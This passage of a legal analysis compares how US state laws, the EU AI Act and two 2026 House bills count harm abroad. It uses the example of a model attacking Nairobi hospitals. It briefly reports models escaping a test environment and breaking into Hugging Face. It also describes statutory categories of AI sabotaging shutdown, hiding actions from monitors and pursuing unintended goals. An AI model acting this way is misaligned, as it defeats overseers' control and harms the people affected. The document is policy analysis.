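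Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, make a similar case in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. They argue that the California and New York proposals of 2025 would impose costs outside those states that outweigh the benefits inside them. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* argues that AI is far more closely tied to interstate commerce than older technologies are, and that the pork decision is therefore a poor guide.

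Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine* (July 2026) tries to get around that decision by arguing that courts should ask whether a state law undermines the conditions for a functioning union before they weigh its costs and benefits. It bases this test on *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925), in which Washington State refused to let a man run a passenger service between Portland and Seattle because the route already had enough transport. The paper also cites the New York sponsor's stated wish to keep the country and the world safe as evidence of how far the state means to reach.

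The comparison with *Buck* is weak, because Washington kept a competitor off the road, whereas the three AI laws do not require a license to release a model. In the a16z interview, Jay makes the stronger objection that some state laws forbid a company to market a model anywhere until it has filed papers with the state, which in effect makes the state's permission necessary for national and even international business. The panel was discussing New York's bill before the governor signed it. Under the enacted laws, a developer can publish its report when it releases the model, and no official has to approve the report.

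Defenders reply that the states are regulating companies that choose to do business there. Kedem writes that a version of this argument helped California in the pork case, since producers could supply a separate line of pork for California or not sell there. A bipartisan group of 24 state attorneys general has defended the states' role by calling them the first responders to consumer complaints, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the Illinois sponsor, told the Associated Press that "we're pretty independent." California lawmakers point to Congress's failure to act, the Cato Institute reports.

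Some conservatives also support the emphasis on disclosure. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* suggests that New York may have gone ahead with the act because it expected disclosure rules to survive in court, or because the politics were favorable.

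The reply is strong for a company that sells access to its model through its own website, because the company can block users in one state, at least roughly, though few large developers would want to give up California. It is weaker for a developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, since that developer may never have targeted New York and cannot control whether someone runs the model there. "Mainly disclosure" also describes Illinois's law less well than the other two, because Illinois makes large developers pay for an outside audit.

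Some critics doubt that a court challenge would succeed. The International Center for Law & Economics, which wants stronger federal control, concludes that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened this check on the states, and that Congress and the executive will have to act instead. Courts probably won't strike down the three laws for their national influence alone. Limiting the definition of harm to local victims would not satisfy the critics, since the same companies would still have nearly the same duties across the country.

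### Federal action and lawsuits since December 2025

Trump's order of December 11, 2025 does not invalidate any state law. It directs federal agencies to put pressure on the states in several ways:

- The Justice Department must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, including on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States on the list lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, as far as the law allows.
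- Other agencies must consider whether they can withhold discretionary grants unless a state agrees not to enforce such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

The last measure could matter most to California, New York and Illinois, because their laws mostly require reporting and disclosure. The 24 attorneys general opposed it, citing the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. The order also calls for a bill in Congress to override state laws.

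The Justice Department created the task force on January 9, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). The task force can't displace a state law by itself, as JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains, because the department has to sue and a court has to grant an injunction. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) predicted that the Commerce Department would treat New York's law as burdensome. Commerce's list of burdensome laws was due by March 11, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The order singled out only Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

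Colorado's AI Act was also the first state AI law that the Justice Department challenged in court. On April 24, 2026, the department moved to join a lawsuit against Colorado by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* reports that xAI's complaint includes claims of extraterritorial regulation and undue burden on commerce. The Justice Department relied instead on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, so its argument does not depend on whether a state can regulate conduct outside its borders. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues report in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that Colorado was not enforcing the law against xAI while the company's request for an injunction was pending.

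In June, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, found no indication that the White House had carried out its threats to challenge a state AI law in court or withhold money. This is hard to reconcile with the Colorado case, unless the finding covers only suits that the federal government starts itself.

In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The judge refused a preliminary injunction on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited so long to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only free-speech claims.

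A third xAI case could matter more for SB 53. xAI sued over a different California law, which requires developers to disclose their models' training data, and a federal district court refused to block it. California has asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning could make other laws that compel AI companies to publish information easier or harder to defend.

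By early December 2026, no publicly known lawsuit had challenged the California, New York or Illinois frontier laws, and no court had ruled on whether they are constitutional or whose deaths they count. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes a lawsuit that four nonprofits filed in San Francisco in November. That suit relies on California's unfair competition law and does not challenge the frontier laws. It asks a judge to stop five companies from developing or releasing new models, which would reach much further beyond California than anything SB 53 requires.

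## Does harm outside the EU count as systemic risk under the AI Act?

Harm that stays entirely outside the EU probably does not count. The AI Act defines systemic risk partly by its impact on the Union market, and it requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level". But the definition concerns what a model can do, so no disaster has to happen first. A model that can shut down hospitals in Nairobi can probably do the same in Naples, so its developer has to address that capability anyway. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" is wider and, read literally, covers a single death anywhere in the world.

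### The wording of Article 3(65)

The European Commission's text of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities ...", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The definition continues with "having a significant impact on the Union market due to their reach", where reach means roughly how widely people use the models. After a comma, it adds "or due to actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, public security, safety, public health or "the society as a whole". The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model to the products and services that other companies build on it.

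The AI Act sets no threshold in deaths or money like those in the American state laws, so sixty deaths, for example, have no special legal status, wherever they occur. A great deal therefore depends on the word "significant". The closest the Act comes to a scale is in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles but not to override them. *Recital 110*, in the European Commission's text, lists many kinds of systemic risk, including a chain reaction with serious effects on a whole community, a whole field of activity or "an entire city".

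### Does every systemic risk need an impact on the Union market?

In the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, the phrase "significant impact on the Union market" clearly applies to a model's reach. It may also apply to the negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, or those effects may be enough by themselves.

If it applies to both, a danger to public health is systemic only when the harm would significantly affect the Union market. Sixty deaths in Nairobi with no consequences in Europe would then fail the test. Foreign harm can still matter indirectly. If a cyberattack closed the port of Singapore and left European factories without parts, the shortage would harm the Union market even if everyone injured was in Asia. But only the shortage in Europe would count toward the test, however many people were hurt in Singapore.

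If the phrase applies only to reach, a serious enough effect on public health suffices, and the text doesn't specify whose health. A large attack on Kenyan hospitals could qualify. Some doubt would remain, because "the society as a whole" is singular and the drafters presumably had European society in mind.

The grammar favors applying the market phrase to both reach and negative effects. The definition repeats "due to" before each, which makes them look like two causes of the same thing, and the only thing nearby for them to cause is the impact on the market. If the phrase applied only to reach, the definition would describe a risk "due to" negative effects, which reverses the usual order of cause and effect. The German version, which has the same authority as every other official language version, puts the market phrase after both causes, so it plainly covers both. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh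 (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, dislike this restriction but also conclude that "a separate market impact needs to be shown".

The best evidence that systemic risk does not require an effect on the EU market is *Recital 111*. It treats a model as presenting systemic risks if the model has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". This wording links the market only to reach, so high-impact capabilities are enough on their own. Recital 110 also lists the dangers without mentioning the market.

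Summaries of the definition often leave out its reference to the EU market. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which applies the Act to a biological model, paraphrases the definition in terms of foreseeable negative effects. The European Commission, in its questions and answers on general-purpose models, describes systemic risks as "risks of large-scale harm". These are short explanations for readers who had no reason to care where the harm occurs, so they are weak evidence about whether the definition has a territorial limit.

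The word "their" also allows an odd reading of the English text. A single risk cannot have "their reach", so the word must refer to the models or their capabilities. Perhaps, then, the models must have a significant impact on the Union market, as in recital 111. The phrase would then work much like a scope clause. Any leading model with many European customers would satisfy it, and we could infer little from it about where victims must be. The German text does not allow this reading, because there the risk has the impact.

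### What counts as the Union market?

Hacker and colleagues describe two ways to understand "Union market". The narrow one covers only economic and commercial interests. It could exclude even serious harm inside the EU, such as an attack that killed sixty patients in Lisbon but barely affected trade. That would be strange, because the definition names public health.

They prefer a wider meaning. They argue that laws create and shape the Union market, and that fundamental rights are among its basic elements. Large-scale discrimination by an AI model could therefore affect the market even if nobody could show a fall in sales.

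This would cover more kinds of harm, but little of the harm outside the EU. A patient in a Nairobi hospital does not normally take part in the Union market, even if that market is defined broadly. The paper argues that the market test fits badly with non-economic harm, and someone could fully accept that argument and still exclude people outside the EU.

### Purpose, scope and classification

Other provisions mostly support a focus on Europe. Under Article 1, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), the Act aims to protect health, safety and rights "against the harmful effects of AI systems in the Union". "In the Union" could describe either the effects or the systems. If it describes the systems, the Act's purpose would cover a system running in Dublin that harmed patients in Nairobi. Reading it as describing the effects seems more natural, especially as the same sentence refers to rights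 in the EU's own Charter.

Because of the limits on scope in Article 2, the Act can fail to cover even harm to European victims. If a developer never offered its model in the EU, the duties for general-purpose models would not apply to that developer, even if the model attacked a hospital in Naples. The Act also excludes AI systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

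Article 51's main test for classifying a model as one with systemic risk is whether it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that it does if its training passed the computing threshold. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria in Annex XIII that include the amount of training data, the model's autonomy and how many people use it.

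One of these criteria is explicitly territorial. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, gives the threshold as 10,000 registered business users in the internal market. This threshold counts customers, who may have little connection to the people a model could harm. A model with two million business users in Africa and 500 in the EU would fall below it, though the Commission could still classify the model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study in a collection published by the Commission's research centre, proposes a method for measuring reach. It mainly addresses risks that grow with use, such as bias in a very popular model.

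A developer might try to escape classification by arguing that its model endangers only people outside the EU. Hacker and colleagues' view leaves room for this argument, because they think a model should have to pose a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it, in addition to having high-impact capabilities. Carey explains that a developer whose model passes the computing threshold may also try to persuade the Commission that the model's "specific characteristics" justify an exception. But the argument would be hard to win with a frontier model, since few of its dangerous capabilities would endanger people on only one continent. The question of whose harm counts will usually arise after classification, when the developer decides which risks to assess.

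### Risks "at Union level"

Those decisions fall under Article 55, which requires a developer to assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", according to the text on euaiact.com.

EU drafters often write "at Union level" to contrast the Union with its member states. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, uses the phrase this way for codes of practice and for a testing environment that the Commission may run in addition to the national ones. The phrase in Article 55 may therefore mean only that a risk must be large enough to concern the Union as a whole. Even so, it directs attention to Europe. Articles 92 and 93 also use it when they empower the Commission to investigate systemic risks and request measures against them.

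This is a second obstacle to counting harm abroad. Suppose a court decided that the market phrase in the definition covers only reach, so that deaths in Kenya could be part of a systemic risk. The developer could still argue that it has no duty to mitigate that risk because it does not exist at Union level.

The source of a risk can be anywhere. If poor security at a laboratory in San Francisco would let criminals steal a model and use it against European hospitals, the developer has to deal with that weakness. Article 55 also separately requires developers to test models to find and reduce systemic risks, and that requirement does not include the words "at Union level".

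### Why the first victims can be elsewhere

Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm, so a developer has to consider harm that has not happened yet. Suppose a developer finds, before release, that its model can break into a hospital's network and disable the hospital's equipment without human help. European hospitals use much the same kind of software as hospitals elsewhere, so harm to public health in the EU is reasonably foreseeable, and the capability can be a systemic risk before anyone has used it.

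If the model later attacks hospitals in Nairobi, the deaths are evidence about that risk. They may show that attacks are more likely than the developer thought, or that its safeguards do not work. Ignoring this evidence until a European hospital was attacked in the same way would make no sense. The Act can therefore require a response to deaths in Kenya without counting them as part of the harm.

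The requirement that a systemic risk be "specific" to the capabilities of the most advanced models could exclude more harms than location does. Hacker and colleagues consider several meanings of "specific" and conclude that the danger has to be significantly greater in these models than in less advanced ones. If a much older model could have carried out the hospital attack just as well, the risk might not be systemic, whether the hospital was inside or outside the EU.

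A gap remains for dangers that cannot spread to Europe, such as a model's potential ability to exploit a flaw in software that only Kenyan hospitals use. The gap could also affect how developers reduce risk. A developer that discovered flaws in hospital software worldwide might warn only European hospitals before releasing its model, then argue that it had reduced the risk at Union level. But fixes to the model itself, such as training it to refuse to attack hospitals, would normally protect people everywhere.

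### The hospital test case

The sixty deaths in Nairobi probably do not count toward systemic risk, because they have no significant impact on the Union market. The model's ability to cause such deaths very probably does count, because the same model could attack hospitals in the EU. The developer should have assessed that ability before the attack and must take the attack into account afterwards. The deaths themselves meet California's threshold, while under the EU Act they are evidence of a risk of future deaths in Europe.

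The definition of a "serious incident" in Article 3(49), by contrast, names no place. Read literally, it covers a single death anywhere if an incident or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" it. It also covers serious harm to property or the environment.

Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure is another listed outcome, but it is less clear that a Nairobi hospital would qualify, since the AI Act takes its definition from a 2022 directive that protects essential services in the EU's internal market. The developer wouldn't need to settle this, because the deaths already count as a listed outcome.

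One of two serious arguments against counting harm outside the EU comes from Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes certain medical and hiring tools. Companies normally report serious incidents involving these systems to the authorities of the member state where they happened, which presupposes that they happened in the EU. But developers of models with systemic risk report to the Commission's AI Office under Article 55, and that duty does not depend on where the incident happened.

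The other argument relies on the difference between a model and an AI system. The definition refers to an incident involving a system, which is the complete product built around a model. If a Kenyan company had built the system and never offered it in Europe, the developer could argue that the incident involved a product outside the Act. This is an example of what Carey calls a regulatory blind spot, since the Act attaches most of the relevant duties to models while much of the harm comes from systems. The counterargument is that the developer's model made the attack possible, and Article 55 exists to bring such information to the regulator. On balance, the Nairobi attack is probably a serious incident, although that conclusion depends mostly on a literal reading of a short phrase.

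### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act leaves a lot of detail to a voluntary code. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, wrote the chapter on safety and security, which companies can follow to show that they comply with Article 55. It names four systemic risks that every company following the chapter has to assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents:** the model makes them much easier to cause, or much more destructive.
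- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model makes it possible to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers.

None of these descriptions mentions harm outside the Union or limits the victims to people inside it. A company testing for cyber offence would run the same tests whether or not harm outside the Union counts. The hospital test case involves cyber offence and perhaps loss of control.

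The Code also refers to the Union market in its general account of what makes a risk systemic. According to Hacker and colleagues, the essential characteristics in its first appendix include a significant market impact, a link to high-impact capabilities and the ability to spread at scale. This supports applying the market phrase to every systemic risk, though the Code cannot change the Act's meaning. The appendix also lists characteristics that add weight to a risk but do not depend on location, such as how quickly the harm develops and how hard it is to reverse.

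A company does not have to prove a market impact before it begins assessing the four named risks. The market test matters more for other risks. Suppose a model used by banks across Latin America systematically refuses loans to one ethnic group. Discrimination is not one of the four named risks, an omission that Hacker and colleagues criticize as a gap in the protection of fundamental rights. The company would have to consider whether the discrimination was a systemic risk under the general criteria. If the model had no such effect in Europe, the company could reasonably conclude that it was not.

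The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. According to the law firm BCLP, a company has two days if its model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days after a serious cybersecurity breach.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are less relevant here because they do not add a rule on where the victims must be. They explain which models and companies the rules cover, and how a model is classified as having systemic risk. The four named risks come from the Code.

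### Why the Act refers to the market

The AI Act defines a threat to public health by its impact on a market partly because the EU can legislate only where its treaties allow it to. The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which permits measures to establish the internal market and make it work. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the compromise text of the Digital Omnibus, cites the same article.

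The EU's Court of Justice enforces this limit. In 2000 it annulled a directive that banned most tobacco advertising, because Article 114's predecessor did not give the EU a general power to regulate. Drafters of later laws therefore have good reason to connect dangers to the market, and a definition that mentions the "Union market" is easier to defend.

But Article 114 did not require this definition. The Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, rests on the same article, and its treatment of systemic risk contains no market test, as Hacker and colleagues point out. The EU's 2024 directive on corporate due diligence also relies partly on Article 114. As adopted, it required large companies to address certain human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains, including those outside Europe. The EU could probably have counted some foreign harm in the AI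 Act too, as long as the law as a whole still served the internal market.

Financial regulation is another likely source of the wording. In 2010, after the financial crisis, the EU defined systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to the financial system that could have serious consequences for "the internal market and the real economy". That definition made sense for failing banks, but the AI Act applies similar language to biological weapons and cyberattacks, where the main concern is usually loss of life.

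### Criticism and defence of the concept

Carey argues that "systemic risk" turns scientific uncertainty about AI into legal uncertainty. The Act's computing threshold does not identify the danger, and Annex XIII lists criteria without explaining how to weigh them. Companies therefore decide much of what counts as systemic risk, since they identify the risks of their own models and took part in the consultations on the Code. A company's safety team may be the first to decide whether a danger to people in Kenya is relevant.

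Hacker and colleagues are more worried that the definition is too narrow. They object to the market test and to the focus on the most advanced models, since older models can also cause widespread harm. They think the Digital Services Act takes a better approach.

The main defence of the Act's concept of systemic risk is that it is flexible. The EU's legislators were still negotiating the Act when ChatGPT appeared, and they wanted a concept that could cover dangers nobody had yet identified. A threshold based on a fixed number of deaths is easier to apply, but it misses harm that builds up slowly or affects elections. Hacker and colleagues also accept that there can be good reasons to place the heaviest duties on only some models, such as sparing small companies and giving developers a clear rule, but they would keep that choice separate from the definition of the risk.

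Because the Act doesn't set a fixed number of deaths as a threshold, the Commission can treat a foreign disaster as a warning and count its indirect effects on Europe. But the definition still refers to the Union market, however loosely the Commission reads "significant", so counting foreign deaths for their own sake would require a very generous interpretation or an amendment.

### What has changed since the summer of 2026

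The EU amended the AI Act this year but left the definitions of systemic risk and serious incident unchanged, along with Articles 51 and 55 and Annex XIII. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on July 27.

The new Article 56(6) no longer lets the Commission approve a code of practice and make it generally valid across the EU, so the Code's list of four risks remains voluntary. When a company builds a high-risk AI system on its own general-purpose model, it now usually reports serious incidents to the AI Office. The Office passes the information to the member state where the company or its representative is based, so the recipient no longer depends on where the incident took place.

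The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2. The law firm Sorainen (2026) reports that on July 20 the Commission adopted detailed rules for evaluating models and conducting proceedings. The Omnibus delayed other parts of the Act but not these powers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained while the Omnibus was still being negotiated. Staffing may limit enforcement more than legal authority does. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the new enforcement team has 38 people, while a report that Lawfare cites recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

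On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Their answers could give the Commission its first systematic view of how companies interpret "at Union level".

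*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, though it has many European users.

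In September, a journalist asked the Commission about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that developers had to get their advanced models under control and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In the quoted remarks, he did not mention where the victims were. A spokesman's answer is weak evidence of how the Commission would interpret the Act, but it is consistent with the idea that an incident outside the EU can reveal a danger to Europe. By early December, no publicly known Commission decision or court judgment had settled whether harm outside the EU can count.

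The Commission's strongest remedies apply only within the EU. They can cut off a company's access to the European market, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. After the Nairobi attack, the Commission could try to have the model withdrawn in all 27 member states, but EU law would still allow the developer to offer it in Kenya.

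## Whose harms would bills in the US Congress count?

Two House bills introduced on July 23, 2026 would count the sixty deaths in Nairobi, because neither requires the harm to affect the territory, people or infrastructure of the United States. Both would also let a federal official order a developer to shut a model down. An order to an American company could cut off users in Kenya as well as in Ohio, whereas the EU can remove a model only from its own market. Senators negotiating a rival bill had published no text by mid-September, but one of them has described a narrower set of dangers.

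### California's definition in a federal bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925 in the U.S. House of Representatives, comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It uses California's definition of catastrophic risk with a few changes. The definition keeps the thresholds of "more than 50 people" and $1 billion, and does not specify where the people or the property must be.

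The federal bill differs from the state laws mainly in its list of causes. It adds a "cyber weapon" to the kinds of weapon covered, and it requires the model's help to be "not publicly available" rather than expert-level. The other causes are the same.

The addition matters when a human hacker uses a model's instructions to attack a hospital. The state definitions exclude such an attack, but the deaths could count under the federal bill if the model had helped the hacker build a cyber weapon. The bill does not define "cyber weapon". A program written to disable ventilators would seem to qualify, but advice on guessing a nurse's password probably would not.

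The bill's scope clauses do require a link to the United States. A frontier developer must operate "in interstate or foreign commerce", and its model must be available or in use in that commerce. In American constitutional law, foreign commerce means trade between the United States and other countries. The bill would therefore cover a San Francisco company that sold its model only to Kenyan hospitals, but not a Shanghai laboratory with no American business. Elsewhere the bill lets developers redact documents to protect "the national security of the United States", but the drafters did not put a similar phrase in the harm definition. The bill's wording is only modest evidence that they intended to count harms abroad, since they took most of the definition from California, and Congress routinely mentions commerce to show that it has the power to legislate.

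Unlike the state laws, the bill also uses the definition to weigh a model's catastrophic risk against its benefits. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, must hire a licensed verification organization. The verifier assesses whether the developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. California's law uses the definition only to decide whether a danger counts.

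This test does not specify where the benefits or risks must occur. Suppose a model would save American hospitals a great deal of money, and its remaining danger was mostly to hospitals in other countries that run outdated software. A verifier following the text would have to consider deaths in those countries, but could also count the model's benefits to patients there. The bill has no formula for comparing lives with savings. Each verifier proposes its own methods when it applies for a license, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security decides whether they are adequate.

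### Does the bill protect Americans or people?

Obernolte has said that the bill will protect Americans from catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, but the bill's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention Americans. The bill has no opening findings about whom it is for, and its official title refers only to oversight of frontier AI in interstate and foreign commerce. The press release from Obernolte's office mentions "American innovation", but that phrase refers to the companies.

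The sponsor's remark is consistent with the bill's text, because a bill can protect Americans by treating deaths abroad as a warning. Courts also give press statements very little weight against the words of a statute. A developer that wanted to exclude foreign deaths would do better to cite how federal courts read federal laws, which would give it a somewhat stronger case than it has under state laws.

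One reason is *Small v. United States*, the gun case in which the Supreme Court read "any court" to mean any American court. *Small* is a precedent on how to read acts of Congress, not state statutes. The other reason is the federal presumption against extraterritoriality. When an act of Congress does not clearly apply abroad, federal courts ask what the statute focuses on and whether the relevant conduct took place in the United States.

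In two Supreme Court cases, the outcome depended on what the Court took to be the law's focus. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australian investors alleged that a Florida company had overstated the value of its assets, which inflated its Australian parent's share price. The Court held that the securities law's focus was the purchase and sale of shares. The investors lost because they had bought their shares in Australia, even though much of the alleged deception happened in Florida. In *WesternGeco v. ION Geophysical* (2018), an American company shipped parts to customers abroad, who assembled them into a system that competed with a patented one for surveying the ocean floor. The Court held that the relevant conduct was supplying the parts from the United States, and it allowed the patent owner to recover profits lost abroad.

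The FRONTIER Act looks more like the patent case. Its duties concern what a developer does with its model, publishes and reports, and the deaths only determine when some of those duties apply. A developer could argue that the bill's focus is preventing catastrophes, and that Congress must have meant American ones. That argument is reasonable but would probably fail, because "more than 50 people" is plain language and a death in Kenya is good evidence of the danger that the bill addresses.

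### The Kill Switch Act: ten deaths, or none

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, comes from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their most powerful AI systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. It covers systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing power, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them.

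The bill's text does not use the term "catastrophic risk". An order depends instead on a "covered incident", which means any of the following outside a test:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Conduct that a developer or operator did not intend kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
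- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second kind requires any harm. Its thresholds are far below those of the FRONTIER Act, but it counts only deaths, so serious injuries don't count toward the ten. An attack that killed nine patients and seriously injured 45 would meet the casualty threshold in Obernolte's bill but not the one in Lieu's. The second kind also doesn't require the deaths to come from a single incident, which makes it harder for a company to treat an attack on several countries as separate, smaller events.

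"Economic damages" seems broader than damage to property, since it could include lost wages or lost business. The lower threshold of $100 million also reduces the disadvantage of places where people own less, but doesn't remove it. If a model emptied savings accounts that held $800 on average, the loss would reach $100 million at 125,000 victims, a tenth of the number required to reach the $1 billion threshold.

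The bill is narrower in one way and broader in another than its sponsors' description. The announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents it as a law for systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", a phrase that does not appear in the bill. The ability to cause a catastrophe would not justify an emergency order, because the Secretary must first determine that a covered incident has occurred. But a model hiding one harmless action from its monitor would count as a covered incident.

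The bill sets no territorial limit on the ten deaths or the $100 million. It mentions other countries once, in a clause that lets the Secretary investigate within the United States and, "consistent with applicable law, outside the United States". The drafters may have been thinking of foreign companies rather than foreign victims, but the clause makes it harder to argue that events abroad are outside the department's remit.

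The term "critical infrastructure" could indirectly introduce a domestic limit. It appears in the bill's first example of a loss-of-control scenario, a system that disobeys instructions in a context involving critical infrastructure. The bill would become part of the Homeland Security Act, which defines critical infrastructure as assets vital to the United States, so a hospital in Nairobi would not normally qualify. But the same example also covers "another high-stakes context", which surely includes a hospital.

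### The hospital test case under the two House bills

The Nairobi attack counts under both bills. Homeland Security could act because the attack had happened, but the Commerce Department, which would enforce much of the FRONTIER Act, would have to find that something similar might happen in the future.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer has 72 hours to report the attack to the Under Secretary, because the attack is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. If people are still in imminent danger, the developer must also tell "a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction over such incident" within 24 hours. The bill does not require the agency to be American, so read literally, it would let the developer meet this second duty by telling the Kenyan police.

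The report does not itself stop the model. To order that, the Secretary of Commerce must find an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as one that is present or impending. Sixty past deaths are evidence of such a risk but do not amount to one, so the Secretary would have no basis for an order if the developer had already fixed the fault. If the model could still attack hospitals, the Secretary could order it stopped even if the next likely targets were all in Kenya.

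The Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days based on a preliminary determination. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and it could be renewed only with a new finding. The developer could ask for a hearing and later challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

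The AI Kill Switch Act gives the company more time to report, 15 days, and sets a simpler test for the government. The attack is a covered incident because it killed more than ten people and neither the developer nor the operator intended it. The Secretary of Homeland Security may therefore order a response "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, from suspending one account to shutting the system down. The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but has to obey in the meantime. Violating the order could cost up to $20 million a day.

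If the attack killed twelve people instead of sixty and did little damage, it would no longer meet the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, although the developer would have to report the attack if it had lost control of the model. But Homeland Security could still order a shutdown.

Both bills say that the Secretary "may" act, so the Secretary could decline to suspend a profitable American product over deaths in Kenya, and neither definition would prevent that. The FRONTIER Act's orders can also apply to particular groups of users, so the Secretary could restrict a model's use in the United States and leave it running elsewhere, or do the opposite. By contrast, if the verifier concludes that a model's safeguards are inadequate and that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, wherever the potential victims are.

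### Two drawbacks of counting deaths abroad

The FRONTIER Act's broad definition could sometimes hurt foreign victims. A licensed verifier would be immune from federal and state claims for losses that occur when a catastrophic risk from a model it assessed materializes. Because the Nairobi attack meets the definition, the patients' families could not bring an ordinary negligence claim under California law against a verifier that had overlooked the danger. If the bill counted only American deaths, the immunity would not cover this attack.

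In the United States, the families could sue the verifier only for willful misconduct. The bill lets "any person" who suffers serious physical injury from such misconduct, or a representative of someone who died from it, sue in federal court, and it requires neither citizenship nor residence. They would need clear and convincing evidence, which is a demanding standard. The immunity does not protect the developer. It also does not mention foreign law, so a Kenyan court could presumably hear a claim under Kenyan law, though collecting the money from an American company might be hard.

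The definition would also limit the President. The emergency procedure would be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If foreign deaths count, this limit would apply even to dangers that exist only abroad. An administration that wanted to cut off a model to protect hospitals in Kenya could not use an older power over exports unless the law granting that power expressly referred to the new procedure. A narrower definition would let the administration use any other powers it had.

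### The Senate's duty of care

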